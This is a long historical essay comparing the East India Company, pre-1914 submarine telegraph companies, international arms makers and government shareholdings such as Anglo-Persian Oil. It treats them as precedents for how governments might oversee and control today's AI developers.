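Ministers first asked for a share of the Bengal taxes in 1767, two years after the Company won the right to collect them. The directors denied that the government had any claim to the revenue but agreed to pay £400,000 a year to keep it. In 1769 and 1770 a famine killed at least a million people in Bengal, and by some estimates many more, while the Company raised taxes. War and corruption used up the Company's money. In June 1772 the collapse of a London bank set off a financial crisis across Europe. Lenders stopped extending the Company's credit, and the Company asked the government for a rescue.

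Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and in return imposed the **Regulating Act of 1773**, which created a governor-general in Bengal with a council of four and named the first holders of all five posts. The directors had said they would sooner refuse the money than accept Parliament's terms, and the prime minister, Lord North, gave way on the largest question, which was who owned Bengal. He needed the Company's monopoly to bring Indian revenue to Britain. To help the Company sell its surplus tea, Parliament also let it ship tea directly to America and undercut the merchants there, who responded with the Boston Tea Party. Dalrymple blames this law for Britain's loss of the thirteen colonies, which overstates its effect, but Parliament was by then making colonial policy to keep a company solvent.

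The directors' refusal to dismiss Hastings in 1782 led to the next act. In 1783 the House of Lords rejected a bill to replace the directors with government appointees, and the ministry fell. **Pitt's India Act of 1784** was milder and passed with the Company's consent. Under it, six commissioners answerable to the government supervised how the Company ruled India, while the directors kept control of its trade and most of its appointments. The act also forbade wars of conquest. The Company's army nevertheless quadrupled between 1769 and 1803, although by the end of that period ministers had a large say in who commanded it. Hastings was tried from 1788 to 1795 and acquitted.

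After that, Parliament changed the Company's role mostly when its charter expired. In 1793 Parliament had renewed the charter for twenty years. By 1813 merchants outside London wanted to trade with India, particularly because Napoleon had closed much of Europe to them. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India but left it tea and the China trade. When the charter expired again in 1833, free trade had become popular, and Parliament ended the China monopoly too and made the Company stop trading. The Company became in effect a contractor that governed India, and its shareholders received a fixed dividend from Indian taxes.

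In 1857 the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and much of northern India joined them. The war killed hundreds of thousands of people. In 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown. The Company remained a legal entity, mainly to pay its dividend, until Parliament bought out the shareholders and dissolved it in 1874.

Dalrymple blames the Company's lobby for the 85 years between the Regulating Act and Crown rule. A parliamentary inquiry had found the Company guilty in 1693 of bribing politicians with its own shares, and estimates of the proportion of MPs who owned its stock in the 1770s range from nearly a quarter to about 40 percent. But ministers could overrule the directors on Indian policy from 1784, only 19 years after the grant of the diwani. Part of the later delay was deliberate, since Britain was gaining an empire and a large army without having to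 run either directly. The Company remained privately owned long after it lost control over its decisions, which resembles what writers on AI now call soft nationalization.

### Why company-states disappeared

Other company-states failed too, and lobbying and scandal in London do not explain those failures. The Dutch East India Company governed more people in Asia than lived in the Netherlands, and for most of the 18th century governing them cost more than its trade brought in. It was effectively bankrupt when the Dutch state nationalized it in 1795. The Hudson's Bay Company had given up its powers of government by 1870 and continued as an ordinary business.

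Phillips and Sharman give two reasons for the decline of companies that both traded and governed. First, the two roles became harder to combine. A company could make money from a chain of fortified ports, but once it ruled a large population it had to pay for courts, tax collectors and a land army. Wars between European states had also spread to Asia. Second, states no longer needed companies to do this work, because by the 19th century they had salaried officials, chosen by competitive examination, and navies that could suppress piracy. In the 1880s several governments revived the old charters for use in Africa and the Pacific, in some cases word for word. Most of the companies they chartered soon failed, and the rest lost money.

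Srivastava argues that Parliament was also reacting to the Company's claim to hold power in its own right. This may explain why Burke and others insisted so strongly that sovereignty could not be shared. It is less convincing as the main cause of Parliament's intervention, because Parliament acted in 1773 when the Company ran out of money, and bankruptcy also ended the Dutch company.

### The comparison with technology companies

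The political scientist Allison Stanger argues that technology companies, particularly AI developers, are repeating the Company's rise much faster. Her 2025 essay *The AI Raj*, excerpted in (Roughly) Daily, describes how the Company began with a narrow charter and drifted into government so gradually that few people noticed, with each gain in efficiency justifying the next transfer of authority. The essay's main modern example is the Department of Government Efficiency, whose stated aim was to find waste. Within weeks, its staff could reportedly alter government databases. Stanger's earlier article *Efficiency − or empire?* treats data access and digital finance as the modern equivalents of trading posts and private armies.

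The history is less gradual than this. The Company could make laws and wage war from 1600, a London court heard it described as a republic in the 1680s, and ministers demanded a share of its Bengal taxes within two years of the Company gaining them. The modern example is also a poor match, because Musk's power at the Department of Government Efficiency, a government office, came from the president, while the Company's power in Bengal came from an army it paid for itself.

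Stanger's argument about time is stronger. On The Jackpot, another site that excerpts the essay, Stanger contrasts congressional hearings, which take months or years, with software that a company can change overnight. Officials in London were slow to control Bengal because of distance. US officials can telephone an AI developer, but they may not know what its newest system can do, or may find out from the company. For AI, the delay that matters is therefore the time a government takes to learn that it should act, since its order could arrive the same day.

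Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) make a more careful comparison in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a paper for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. They find five parallels between the East India companies and SpaceX. Both served commercial and national purposes, worked where law was weak, dominated their market, blurred public and private interests, and benefited from rivalry between states. SpaceX launched close to 80 percent of the mass that reached orbit in 2025, up from less than 10 percent in 2014. Marcuzzi and Terzi say that similar pressures may apply to AI.

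Marcuzzi and Terzi compare this with the companies' peak shares of the sea trade between Europe and Asia. Dalrymple makes the same comparison and says the English company controlled about three-quarters of the tonnage in the 1820s. Marcuzzi and Terzi are more cautious about that figure. It covers all British trade with Asia, and the Company had lost its Indian monopoly in 1813.

Marcuzzi and Terzi's argument about rivalry applies most directly to AI. Britain hesitated to weaken the Company while France and the Netherlands had companies of their own, and a US government that fears falling behind China has the same reason to leave its leading developers alone. They warn that governments grow more dependent on such companies in the meantime. When Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts in 2025, Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carried American astronauts to the International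 Space Station. Neither carried out his threat. An individual AI developer has less of this power, because a government that loses one supplier can turn to several others with models nearly as good.

Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge that space has no population to conquer or tax, but they think this changes only what companies do there, not how they gain power. The Company's history suggests that it also changes how they gain power. Before 1765 the Company was a rich trading firm that depended on a royal charter and a Mughal permit. In Bengal it gained a tax income that no customer could withdraw and soldiers to defend that income, and its governors claimed to rule in their own right only after that. An AI developer has no tax income or soldiers, and its customers can cancel. Dalrymple wrote in 2019 that the largest modern corporations were "tame beasts" beside the Company, a passage quoted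 in History News Network's *William Dalrymple’s Case Study*. In the 2026 essay he calls the technology giants in many ways as powerful as the Company at its height, but he first supports this by comparing their market value with national GDP, and he concedes that they have no armies or territory.

AI developers also have no charter. Anyone with enough money and skill may compete with them, whereas the Company could have a rival's ship stopped in the Thames. But the Company's charter expired every twenty years, which gave Parliament a regular chance to change the terms, and both of the Company's monopolies ended at these renewals. American AI developers are incorporated under general company law, usually with no end date. Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest that large government contracts could serve the same purpose, with new conditions at each renewal, though this works only while the company still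 needs the government's business.

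## Private submarine telegraph companies before 1914

In the late eighteenth century, a letter from London took about five months to reach India. By the early 1870s, a telegram could get there within hours over undersea cables owned by private companies. Most of these companies were British, and the merchant John Pender ran the largest group. The British government owned few cables, but it still cut Germany's direct telegraph link with the United States within hours of entering the First World War.

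### Why cables mattered and who built them

In January 1879 a Zulu army destroyed a British force at Isandlwana. No cable reached South Africa, so the news took about three weeks to get to London. The government signed a contract for a South African cable later that year. With a cable, ministers could send reinforcements or stop a governor from starting a war.

Cables also gave power over other people's messages. Signals faded over long distances, so a telegram to Asia or southern Africa passed through a chain of stations, where clerks read it and keyed it again onto the next cable. Whoever controlled a station could copy, delay or stop a message. Senders could hide their meaning in code unless a government forbade it.

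Early cables often failed, and private investors took most of the risk. The British Treasury had guaranteed investors a return on a Red Sea cable. The cable had failed by 1860, but the Treasury kept paying them for decades. After the failure, ministers were reluctant to give companies more money.

Pender had made his fortune in cotton and backed the early Atlantic cables. The encyclopedia entry *Eastern Telegraph Company* dates his main company to 1872, when four firms with cables between Britain and India merged. Its affiliates extended the network to East Asia, Australia and the coasts of Africa. *Communication and empire* (Winseck and Pike, 2008) describes how Pender won markets in South America by obtaining exclusive cable landing rights for 25 to 60 years and making agreements with possible competitors before they could undercut him. Governments built more cables in the fifteen years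 to 1910 than ever before, but they still owned less than 20 percent of the world's network that year.

Britain's share of the world's cable depends on how one counts. In a chapter of NASA's *Beyond the Ionosphere*, the historian Daniel Headrick gives British firms 56.2 percent in 1908, American firms 19.5 percent and French firms 9.4 percent. The Finnish historian Jorma Ahvenainen estimates that about 80 percent was British or British-owned until the First World War, apparently because he includes foreign firms owned by British investors.

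Headrick thinks his figure overstates Britain's commercial position, because two American firms owned the transatlantic cables, which were the busiest. He also thinks it understates Britain's military position, because many foreign cables passed through Britain or its colonies.

### Control without ownership

A submarine cable, unlike a satellite link, has to come ashore at both ends. Companies needed permission to land their cables, and the British government attached conditions to that permission. It bought no shares in Pender's companies, although it chose that method for oil in 1914.

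A Colonial Office paper written during the South African War collects the most important emergency clauses from cable companies' licenses and contracts. The license of Western Union, an American company, allowed a minister to take possession of the company's works in the United Kingdom by signing a warrant. Each warrant lasted a week, but the minister could renew it for as long as the emergency continued. The Treasury had to compensate the company for lost profits, and an arbitrator would settle the amount if they disagreed. The 1879 contract for the South African cable set no weekly limit on possession and required the companies to help the government use the line.

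According to Chest of Books' *The Neutral Use Of Cables*, English companies' rate schedules also gave government dispatches priority on demand, barred stations from employing foreigners, and prohibited lines from passing through an office under a foreign government's control. Companies did not follow the last rule everywhere, since both telegraph routes from London to the Cape in the 1890s ran through Lisbon.

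Subsidies gave the British government a say in where cables went. Winseck and Pike report that it paid the country's cable companies about $13.9 million between 1880 and 1902, more than half of it for lines to Africa, where there was little commercial traffic.

The companies also had good reason to cooperate. Colonial Office records show that when Eastern applied to lay two new cables from Cornwall to Gibraltar, officials drafted a clause requiring it to censor the messages of countries at war, but left it out because Eastern promised to accept it later if asked. Some colonies had let companies land cables without a license. The Law Officers' *Legal Position of Cable Companies who had Landed Cables in Certain Colonies* (1903) sets out the Colonial Office's view that the government could withdraw its permission in these cases at any time, unless the company could show that its letters with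 the government amounted to a contract.

The South African War began in October 1899 between Britain and two Boer republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State. Neither republic had a coast, and their overseas telegrams depended on lines that connected to Eastern's cables. In February 1900, a minister told the House of Commons that Britain had suspended coded telegrams to and from fourteen territories and that all other telegrams had to pass a censor at Aden or Cape Town (Hansard 1900). An international convention allowed this as long as Britain notified the other members.

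The fourteen territories included German East Africa, French Madagascar and Portuguese Mozambique. A British company relayed their telegrams at stations on British soil, so Britain could read and stop messages between neutral countries and their own colonies. *The Cable Service*, a newspaper report from November 1899, describes the French press's anger at this. French papers called Portugal Britain's "accomplice" because Portuguese telegrams to Delagoa Bay, in Mozambique, were exempt.

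The restrictions also hurt British merchants, who used codes to save money because companies charged by the word. In August 1900 a member of Parliament asked the government to allow approved codes in telegrams to Natal, pointing out that coded messages could already reach South Africa through Delagoa Bay. The control was therefore incomplete, but the government had imposed it without buying or seizing the company. During the war Eastern laid a more direct cable from Cape Town through the British islands of St Helena and Ascension.

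### The publicly owned Pacific cable

Britain helped pay for a public cable even though it could apparently direct private ones easily. The Pacific cable, which ran from Canada to Australia and New Zealand, opened in 1902 at a cost of nearly £2 million. Britain, Canada, New Zealand and three Australian colonies owned it jointly. Its route to Australia touched only British territory and avoided the Mediterranean, where an enemy could easily cut the existing lines.

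Price mattered as much as defense to some of the partners. Eastern Extension, Pender's company in Asia and Australia, had a monopoly and charged high prices. It opposed the project because it did not want to build a second route that would take business from its first. Governments could use license conditions to restrict what a company did, but not to make it build a cable that would lose it money.

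Supporters of public ownership also worried about a foreign takeover. The Canadian engineer Sandford Fleming had long campaigned for a chain of state-owned cables around the world. A 1902 paper in the Colonial Office files that argues for his plan raises the possibility that German, French or American investors might buy control of Eastern and its affiliates at "the most critical moment".

A government committee had just considered buying all the British companies and decided against it. The newspaper report *British Cables* gives the committee's reasons: the companies' stock was worth about £25 million, the state had a poor record of negotiating such purchases, and public owners would face constant pressure to raise wages and cut rates. The committee preferred private cables, with several alternative routes to each place that mattered in war, and wanted exceptions only where the national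 interest required them.

Eastern Extension responded by making separate deals with the partners. New South Wales joined the Pacific project on December 31, 1900, and sixteen days later signed an agreement that let the company open its own offices there in return for lower rates. In 1903 Australia's new federal government negotiated a similar agreement for the whole country. Letters in the New Zealand General Assembly's *Agreement between Commonwealth and Eastern Extension Company* (1903) show that this angered New Zealand's prime minister, Richard Seddon. He wrote that his government would never have joined the Pacific project if it had known, since every message the company won meant a larger loss for the public cable's owners.

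In return, the company agreed with Australia not to sell its cables between Australia and Britain without first offering them to the two governments, at a price set by agreement or arbitration. This contract clause met much of Fleming's concern about a foreign takeover, although it covered a sale of the cables and not a purchase of the company's shares.

### How France and Germany responded

In the 1880s and 1890s every European power with African colonies relied on Eastern's affiliates there. The French, German and Portuguese governments paid these affiliates about $2.5 million in subsidies, according to Winseck and Pike. The risk of this dependence became clear to France in 1898, when French and British expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda on the Nile. The French commander had no telegraph of his own, and his government could reach him quickly only over the British line through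 Egypt.

Both countries then built or bought cables. Germany laid 7,375 miles in seven years for about $6 million, according to Chest of Books' *Submarine Telegraphs*. France's postal authority bought the South American Cable Company from Pender's own group in 1902, but the company kept a British board alongside a French one until the war. A private German company opened a line to South America in 1911. Eastern held exclusive rights in much of that continent, so France and Germany could get access only by joining its cartel, whose members charged the same rates and divided the revenue.

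Germany had more success in the North Atlantic. The British government backed an older cartel led by a British company and tried to make a new German firm deal with it. The German firm instead joined a rival group led by the American-owned Commercial Cable Company and bypassed London. But the German firm's cables started at Emden, on the North Sea, and had to pass through the English Channel.

### August 1914

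In 1912 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which prepared Britain's war plans, decided that cutting Germany's cables should be one of Britain's first acts in a war between them, and the government issued a secret standing order. Britain declared war late on August 4, 1914, and in the early hours of August 5 the cable ship *Alert* grappled for the German lines in the Channel and cut them. Ashdown (2021), in *CS Alert*, uses the episode to think about offensive cyber operations. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, written after the war, says Germany lost its direct connection with the United States within four hours. The Allies later captured about 20,000 nautical miles of German cable.

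Germany attacked British cables too. In September 1914 one of its cruisers cut the publicly owned Pacific cable at Fanning Island. In November the cruiser *Emden* landed men at Eastern Extension's station in the Cocos Islands. The staff radioed a warning, and an Australian warship arrived that morning and wrecked the *Emden*. Repairs and alternative routes kept the damage small, and the Museum of the History of Science in Oxford describes the British network as essentially uninterrupted throughout the war.

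Germany was left with radio, which anyone could overhear, and other countries' cables. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico against the United States. The American government had been letting German diplomats use its telegraph line from Berlin, which ran through Britain. British codebreakers read the telegram and passed it to Washington. Its publication in March helped bring the United States into the war the following month. Britain benefited here from the cable's route, regardless of who owned it.

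### Tools of empire or members of a cartel

In *The Invisible Weapon* (1991), Headrick describes how governments increasingly treated the cable business as an instrument of power as their rivalries sharpened after 1890. Winseck and Pike think that Headrick and Paul Kennedy, whose 1971 article on imperial cables is the other standard account, read the conflict of 1914 back into earlier decades, and that the companies cooperated across borders far more than they fought. In East Asia, for example, Eastern and the Danish firm Great Northern divided the market before either had laid a cable. Great Northern took everything north of Shanghai, Eastern took everything south of Hong Kong, and they split the revenue from the area in between.

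Winseck and Pike also distrust tables that classify cables by nationality. The Commercial Cable Company presented two of its affiliates as British to win subsidies from the British government, and presented itself to Congress as "all-American" when it wanted to lay the first American cable across the Pacific. It laid the cable, but nearly two decades later it emerged that Eastern and Great Northern secretly owned three-quarters of the company that operated it.

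The Spanish-American War of 1898 is a better test than peacetime business of whom the companies obeyed when governments fought. An account in the Colonial Office files shows that they obeyed the state whose law they were under. On April 25, the day Congress declared war, the United States took formal control of the seven cable systems that ended in New York. The companies' presidents promised in writing to follow the army's instructions, and staff swore to obey its censor. Commercial and Western Union then refused to carry any Spanish government telegrams across the Atlantic. British and French companies refused only Spanish government telegrams to or from the United States, and continued to carry the rest between British or French territories.

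Some of the Spanish telegrams traveled through Halifax and Bermuda. Winseck and Pike identify the company whose cable linked the two places as one of Commercial's two British affiliates. If they are right, Commercial, an American company, turned Spain's messages away while its London-registered subsidiary carried them. So a company might be vague about its nationality when it wanted a subsidy, but in wartime its place of registration and the landing points of its cables mattered more than who owned its shares.

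On balance, private ownership strengthened Britain. Investors, foreign customers and even rival governments paid for a much larger network than the Treasury was willing to fund, and Britain could take control of the stations on its territory as soon as a minister signed an order. Foreign governments would probably have been slower to rely on cables that belonged to the British state. The drawbacks were high rates, poor service where there was little trade, and a company that could play the empire's governments off against each other, but these were mostly peacetime problems.

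The arrangement worked because the companies could not move their stations out of the government's reach and had little reason to resist, since the government had promised to compensate them. The companies did not have to be British. Western Union leased the last two British-owned Atlantic cables in 1911, leaving American firms in charge of the busiest route in the world, but Britain could still censor their messages in 1914 because the cables came ashore in Ireland and Cornwall.

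## Armaments firms that sold across borders, from Krupp and Vickers to the Nye Committee

An arms maker could ship guns to almost any government that paid, whereas a telegraph station had to stay in the country that licensed it. Before 1914 the largest private arms makers were Krupp in Germany, Schneider in France, and Vickers and Armstrong in Britain. Each supplied its own government and also sold to countries that government might have to fight.

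### Why arms makers needed foreign customers

Home orders were too irregular to keep a large works busy, and private firms had to share them with state factories. In the 1860s the British government decided that its own arsenal at Woolwich could make Armstrong's new gun, and canceled the company's contract. Armstrong went about seventeen years without British orders and survived on exports. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 all the guns of the Japanese fleet were Armstrong's, according to Grace's Guide, an encyclopedia of British industry. By 1912 Krupp had sold foreign governments roughly half the guns it had ever made.

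The firms also limited competition with each other. In 1902 Vickers and Armstrong agreed to exchange designs for British work without charging royalties, and in 1913 they agreed to split their business equally worldwide. Citing the historian Jonathan Grant, Arming All Sides' *Brothers in Arms?*, a history by critics of the arms trade, reports that the two firms won 63 percent of the business in South America, East Asia, Turkey and Greece between 1900 and 1914, with sales of almost £35 million. *The Business of Armaments* (Spear, 2023) found that they also colluded on international prices.

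Arms makers exported both weapons and the means to make them. When the United States began building a modern navy in the 1880s, it chose Schneider's steel armor. Schneider then designed an armor plant for the Bethlehem Iron Company in Pennsylvania and trained its engineers, according to Dredge's *The Works Of Messrs. Schneider And Co* (1900).

### The armor-plate patent pool

Battleship armor needed a hard face to break up shells and a tough back to keep the plate from cracking. In the early 1890s the American engineer Hayward Harvey hardened the face of steel plates by adding carbon and then chilling it, but the plates still tended to crack. Krupp solved this in 1894 with a nickel-chromium steel alloy and a new heat treatment.

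The British Admiralty, which ran the navy, wanted Krupp's armor but would never have ordered it from a German company. Krupp therefore licensed its process for making the armor to British firms for £4 or £5 a ton (Corker, *The Business and Technology of the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1900-1930*, 2016). The license required the firms to tell Krupp about any improvements they made. Vickers later developed a version of the process that did not need added carbon and gave Krupp the details.

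From 1900, Harvey United Steel, a company based in Britain, held both the Harvey and the Krupp patents. Its shareholders came to include five British armor makers, three French, two German and two American, and its chairman was Albert Vickers. The members handled royalties and also divided up armor orders from countries outside the group. The American firms left in 1908, the last of the patents expired in 1909, and the company closed in 1912.

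Critics saw the pool as a conspiracy. Corker disagrees, because the Admiralty itself had chosen Krupp's armor after long deliberation. Governments also made such deals directly. In 1893 the US government agreed to pay Harvey's company half a cent per pound of finished plate, according to a court opinion on FindLaw. But countries with no armor industry had more reason to complain, since the firms that might have competed for their orders had divided those orders among themselves in advance.

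British and German manufacturers shared armor patents and improvements, so both navies used the same kind of armor and neither could keep a lead in it for long. The naval race depended instead on how many ships each country could afford and how fast its industry could build them.

### Krupp's fuses in British shells

In 1902 Vickers licensed Krupp's designs for the fuses that explode a shell in flight or on impact. A second contract, in 1908, covered machinery for making the fuses. Krupp's British patent expired on July 16, 1914, less than three weeks before Britain entered the war. But Vickers and another British firm, Coventry Ordnance Works, had agreed to keep paying after that date in return for Krupp's trade secrets.

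British firms owed Krupp money for fuses that the British army was firing at German soldiers. When members of Parliament asked who was paying, a minister said in May 1915 that the government paid no royalty as such, though the firms' agreements with Krupp "no doubt" affected the price of fuses (Hansard). In July the War Office called the agreements "a private arrangement, in which the War Office has no power to intervene" (Hansard).

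Wartime law stopped the royalties from reaching Krupp in Germany. Arming All Sides' *Vickers and Krupp* (2014), which draws on British government files, reports that Vickers stopped setting the royalties aside for Krupp but still included them in its prices. In 1916 the government suspended the contracts and promised to cover up to £320,000 of any claim Krupp might make later. By the end of the war, it had paid about £300,000 for royalties through Vickers's prices, and it later deducted money from its final settlement with Vickers to recover overpayments.

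After the war, Krupp claimed more than £300,000 plus interest before a tribunal for British and German debts. Vickers argued that the Treaty of Versailles had dissolved the agreement, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Echo of the War* (1924). The two firms settled in 1926 for £40,000. Vickers had made an estimated 14 million fuses of one type alone, so the settlement came to less than a penny per fuse, while the government's contracts had allowed for a royalty of 14 pence. It is unclear who paid. *Arming All Sides* says Vickers did, but in 1939 a minister answering a question about Treasury payments cited the same £40,000 (Hansard).

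Krupp owned the design of the fuse, but once Vickers had learned to make it, Krupp could not stop Vickers or direct the fuse's use in Britain. The patent gave Krupp only a claim for money, which took years to settle.

### What firms told governments about their rivals

Arms firms knew a good deal about their foreign competitors and could profit by alarming their own governments. In May 1906 Herbert Mulliner, managing director of Coventry Ordnance Works, warned the Admiralty that Krupp was greatly expanding its capacity to make heavy naval guns and their mountings. Mulliner's own firm wanted to sell mountings, which took longer to build than a battleship's hull and so largely determined how fast a country could expand its fleet.

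By early 1909 the Admiralty had separate reports that Germany was secretly ordering battleships ahead of schedule. It feared that Germany would have 17 or even 21 of the newest type by the spring of 1912, when Britain expected to have 18. Mulliner met the prime minister on March 3. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", Parliament approved eight battleships that year. Germany had only nine in March 1912, according to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, which treats the affair as a conspiracy for profit.

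The Admiralty's files do not support that account. Seligmann (2010), in *Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare*, found that officials had distrusted Mulliner from the start because of his commercial interest. One wrote in 1906 that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable". They also had better sources, since Krupp often let foreign officers tour its works at Essen and British naval attachés saw the new construction for themselves. Coventry Ordnance Works still had no orders for heavy mountings in July 1909 (Hansard), and Mulliner lost his job. He may have added to the political pressure, but the Admiralty would have been worried without him. It sincerely believed its forecast of the German fleet, which turned out to be badly wrong.

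In Germany, Krupp's agent in Berlin gave money and favors in return for confidential information from the war and navy ministries about other firms' bids, designs and tests, which Krupp used to underbid them. In November 1912 the socialist deputy Karl Liebknecht received 17 such reports in an anonymous envelope (Bösch, *Krupps „Kornwalzer“*, 2005). One of the accused officers told the court that there should be no secrets between the state and Krupp (Papers Past). The court sentenced seven officers to between one and six months in prison (Otago Witness, *The Krupp Scandal*, 1913). The agent later received four months, and a Krupp director paid a fine.

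Liebknecht also accused another German firm of trying to invent a foreign threat. The Spectator described an old letter in which the firm asked to have a French newspaper report that France was about to double its order of machine guns. The report would have given German officials who believed it a reason to buy more machine guns. The letter is better evidence of deliberate scaremongering than anything in Mulliner's case, but it does not prove that the firm's attempt changed what Germany bought.

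### The seizure of two Ottoman battleships

In the summer of 1914 Vickers and Armstrong were completing two battleships for the Ottoman Empire, the *Reşadiye* and the *Sultan Osman I*. Russia, the empire's rival in the Black Sea, had asked Britain in May to hold them back. According to an unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, and the head of the Admiralty, Winston Churchill, replied that the government had no right to interfere in private contracts. Grey had made a similar argument in Parliament, telling a member who asked about another Ottoman contract with the two firms that it was the result of "private negotiations" (Arming All Sides' *Ottoman Navy Scandal* (2014)).

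Churchill moved to take the battleships *Sultan Osman I* and *Reşadiye* at the end of July, before Britain entered the war. Turkish crews were already at the shipyards and were due to take them over on August 2. The government gained both ships within days, and the companies did not resist. The Royal Navy renamed them *Agincourt* and *Erin*. Vickers later asked whether the Admiralty also wanted the other warships that British yards were building for the Ottomans.

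The seizure caused outrage in Turkey. According to *Our Dear Reşadiye*, an article on the loans behind Ottoman naval rearmament, the common story that public donations had paid for the ships in full is a legend, but people believed it at the time, which left the Ottoman government with fewer options. History Ireland's *Seizure of the Sultan Osman and Reşadiye* repeats the story. The catalog of the Churchill Archives Centre (1914) lists a telegram of August 18 about the Ottoman war minister's favorable reaction to a message from Churchill about compensation, although some accounts say that Britain offered none.

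By then it was too late. On August 10 the Ottomans had let two German cruisers through the Dardanelles, and they then pretended to buy them while keeping the German crews, partly in retaliation for the seizure. In late October the cruisers took part in an attack on Russian ports that brought the empire into the war. Britain's action was probably not the main cause, since Ottoman leaders had started negotiating an alliance with Germany before the seizure and signed it on August 2. But the seizure made the alliance easier to defend in public, and it gave every other foreign customer of a British shipyard reason to worry about the British government as well as the company.

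### The Nye Committee

After the war, public suspicion of arms makers grew. The Covenant of the League of Nations called private arms manufacture "open to grave objections", and in 1921 a League commission accused firms of spreading war scares and forming international rings to keep prices high. In 1933 Dorothy Detzer of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom asked several American senators to open an inquiry, according to Spartacus Educational's *Munitions Investigating Committee*. The next year the Senate created a special committee to investigate the manufacture and sale of arms. Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, chaired it.

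The Nye Committee held 93 hearings between September 1934 and February 1936 and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and Pierre du Pont, whose family company made explosives. It soon exposed an agreement between Vickers and Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, to divide the world market. It also found that American firms had paid commissions to foreign officials that amounted to bribes.

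The evidence that arms makers had caused the war was much weaker. The committee documented large wartime profits but found "little hard evidence of an active conspiracy", according to the U.S. Senate's own history. Its final report, *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936), accepted that arms makers alone had not started wars, but objected to leaving them free to frighten governments into arming. It noted that almost none of the American companies made only military goods. Big suppliers such as General Electric, General Motors and du Pont sold mostly to civilians, so they did not need a war to stay in business.

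Four of the committee's seven members wanted the government to own enough plants to build all of its warships and make its own armor, guns and powder, while the other three preferred strict control of private firms. Congress did not nationalize the industry, and the Senate had already cut off the committee's funds after Nye attacked the late president Woodrow Wilson over his conduct before the United States entered the war. Jacobin's *Congress Must Investigate War Profiteers Once Again* (2026) argues for a new inquiry into today's defense contractors.

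The committee had more influence on trade. The Neutrality Act of August 1935 banned arms exports to countries at war, and a second act in 1936 banned most loans to them. Nye campaigned for these laws and the publicity from the hearings helped, though most Americans already wanted to stay out of another European war.

The 1935 act also made arms manufacturers and exporters register with the State Department and obtain a license for each foreign shipment, even in peacetime. Britain had introduced a general licensing system in 1931. In 1939 Congress ended the ban on arms sales to countries at war but kept the licenses. The US government has since applied export controls to advanced computer chips and AI models. When a company needs permission for every foreign sale, a government can no longer use the excuse Grey used in 1914, that the sale is a private matter.

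### Public ownership in Britain and France

Britain's Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms considered in 1935 and 1936 whether the state should take over the industry. It re-examined old scandals, including Mulliner's conduct, but unlike Nye's committee it could not compel witnesses. Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, opposed a state monopoly, arguing that private firms gave Britain spare capacity it would need in a war and that their export orders helped pay for it. The commission concluded that a monopoly was undesirable but recommended much stronger government control over private firms and their exports. The government, by then rearming against Germany, rejected many of its proposals.

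France went further. On August 11, 1936, about ten weeks after taking office, the left-wing Popular Front government passed a law allowing it to nationalize arms production. The state compensated the owners and took over Schneider's artillery workshops at Le Creusot and Renault's tank workshop. It also grouped most aircraft makers into companies in which it held a majority. But Schneider kept its ordinary steel business and, until 1938, a large stake in the Czechoslovak arms maker Škoda, so nationalization in France did not take its owners out of the international arms trade.

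### The judgment of later historians

Historians have mostly rejected the idea that arms makers controlled governments. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis (2011), in *Armaments firms, the state procurement system, and the Naval Industrial Complex*, found close ties between the Admiralty and a small group of British contractors before 1914, but concluded that these ties did not lead to profiteering and helped Britain outbuild Germany. Spear argues that Armstrong and Vickers were at first independent of the British state, but that by 1955 the firms and the state depended on each other. Phillips (2023), in *Review of The Business of Armaments*, finds this argument convincing. The firms had built their markets in Latin America, Asia and the Ottoman Empire mostly with very little government help.

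The industry's troubles after 1918 also count against the idea that it could create wars when it needed them. The Treaty of Versailles barred Krupp from nearly all arms production. British firms lost most of their orders at home and abroad. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* quotes an earlier historian's judgment that the industry "reached the verge of extinction". Armstrong survived only by merging with Vickers in 1927, with financial help from the government.

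Grant gives more weight to the buyers. His 2007 book, *Rulers, Guns, and Money*, links the naval races in South America and between Greece and Turkey to those countries' own rivalries. Arms makers offered bribes and arranged credit to win orders, which made the races more expensive, but Brazil and Argentina bought battleships mainly because they feared each other. Grant's *Between Depression and Disarmament* extends the study of private arms firms to interwar Eastern Europe and rejects their popular image as merchants of death. Arms firms could still change a regional balance of power by agreeing to sell, because Brazil, Greece and the Ottoman Empire could not build modern battleships themselves.

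## Government shareholdings from Anglo-Persian Oil to Intel and the AI developers

In June 1914, Winston Churchill asked Parliament for £2.2 million to buy shares in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company. The US government became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and in 2026 it discussed taking shares in the leading AI developers. A government can gain income, inside information, a veto, protection against a foreign buyer or full control from its shares, but it rarely gains all of these. What it gains often depends more on the terms of the deal than on the percentage it holds.

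A small ordinary stake gives a government a claim on a company's profits but rarely control of its board. A golden share may carry no claim on profits, but it lets the government appoint a director or veto certain decisions, such as a sale to foreigners. A government that can appoint a director also gains information, because directors see the company's internal papers.

### Oil for the British navy

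By June 1914 Britain had built or begun nearly 250 warships that ran partly or wholly on oil. The Admiralty thought it could not build good destroyers or light cruisers that burned coal. But Britain had plenty of coal and very little oil, and a ship designed for oil alone could not switch to coal.

Churchill was worried about the price of the navy's oil in peacetime. He did not expect the navy to run out in a war, when Britain would pay any price and the fleet would protect the tankers. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914), he said that Standard Oil and Royal Dutch Shell dominated the market and that the price to the Admiralty had more than doubled in a few years. Anglo-Persian was one of the few British companies still independent of them. It had rights to the oil under about half a million square miles of Persia for nearly fifty more years.

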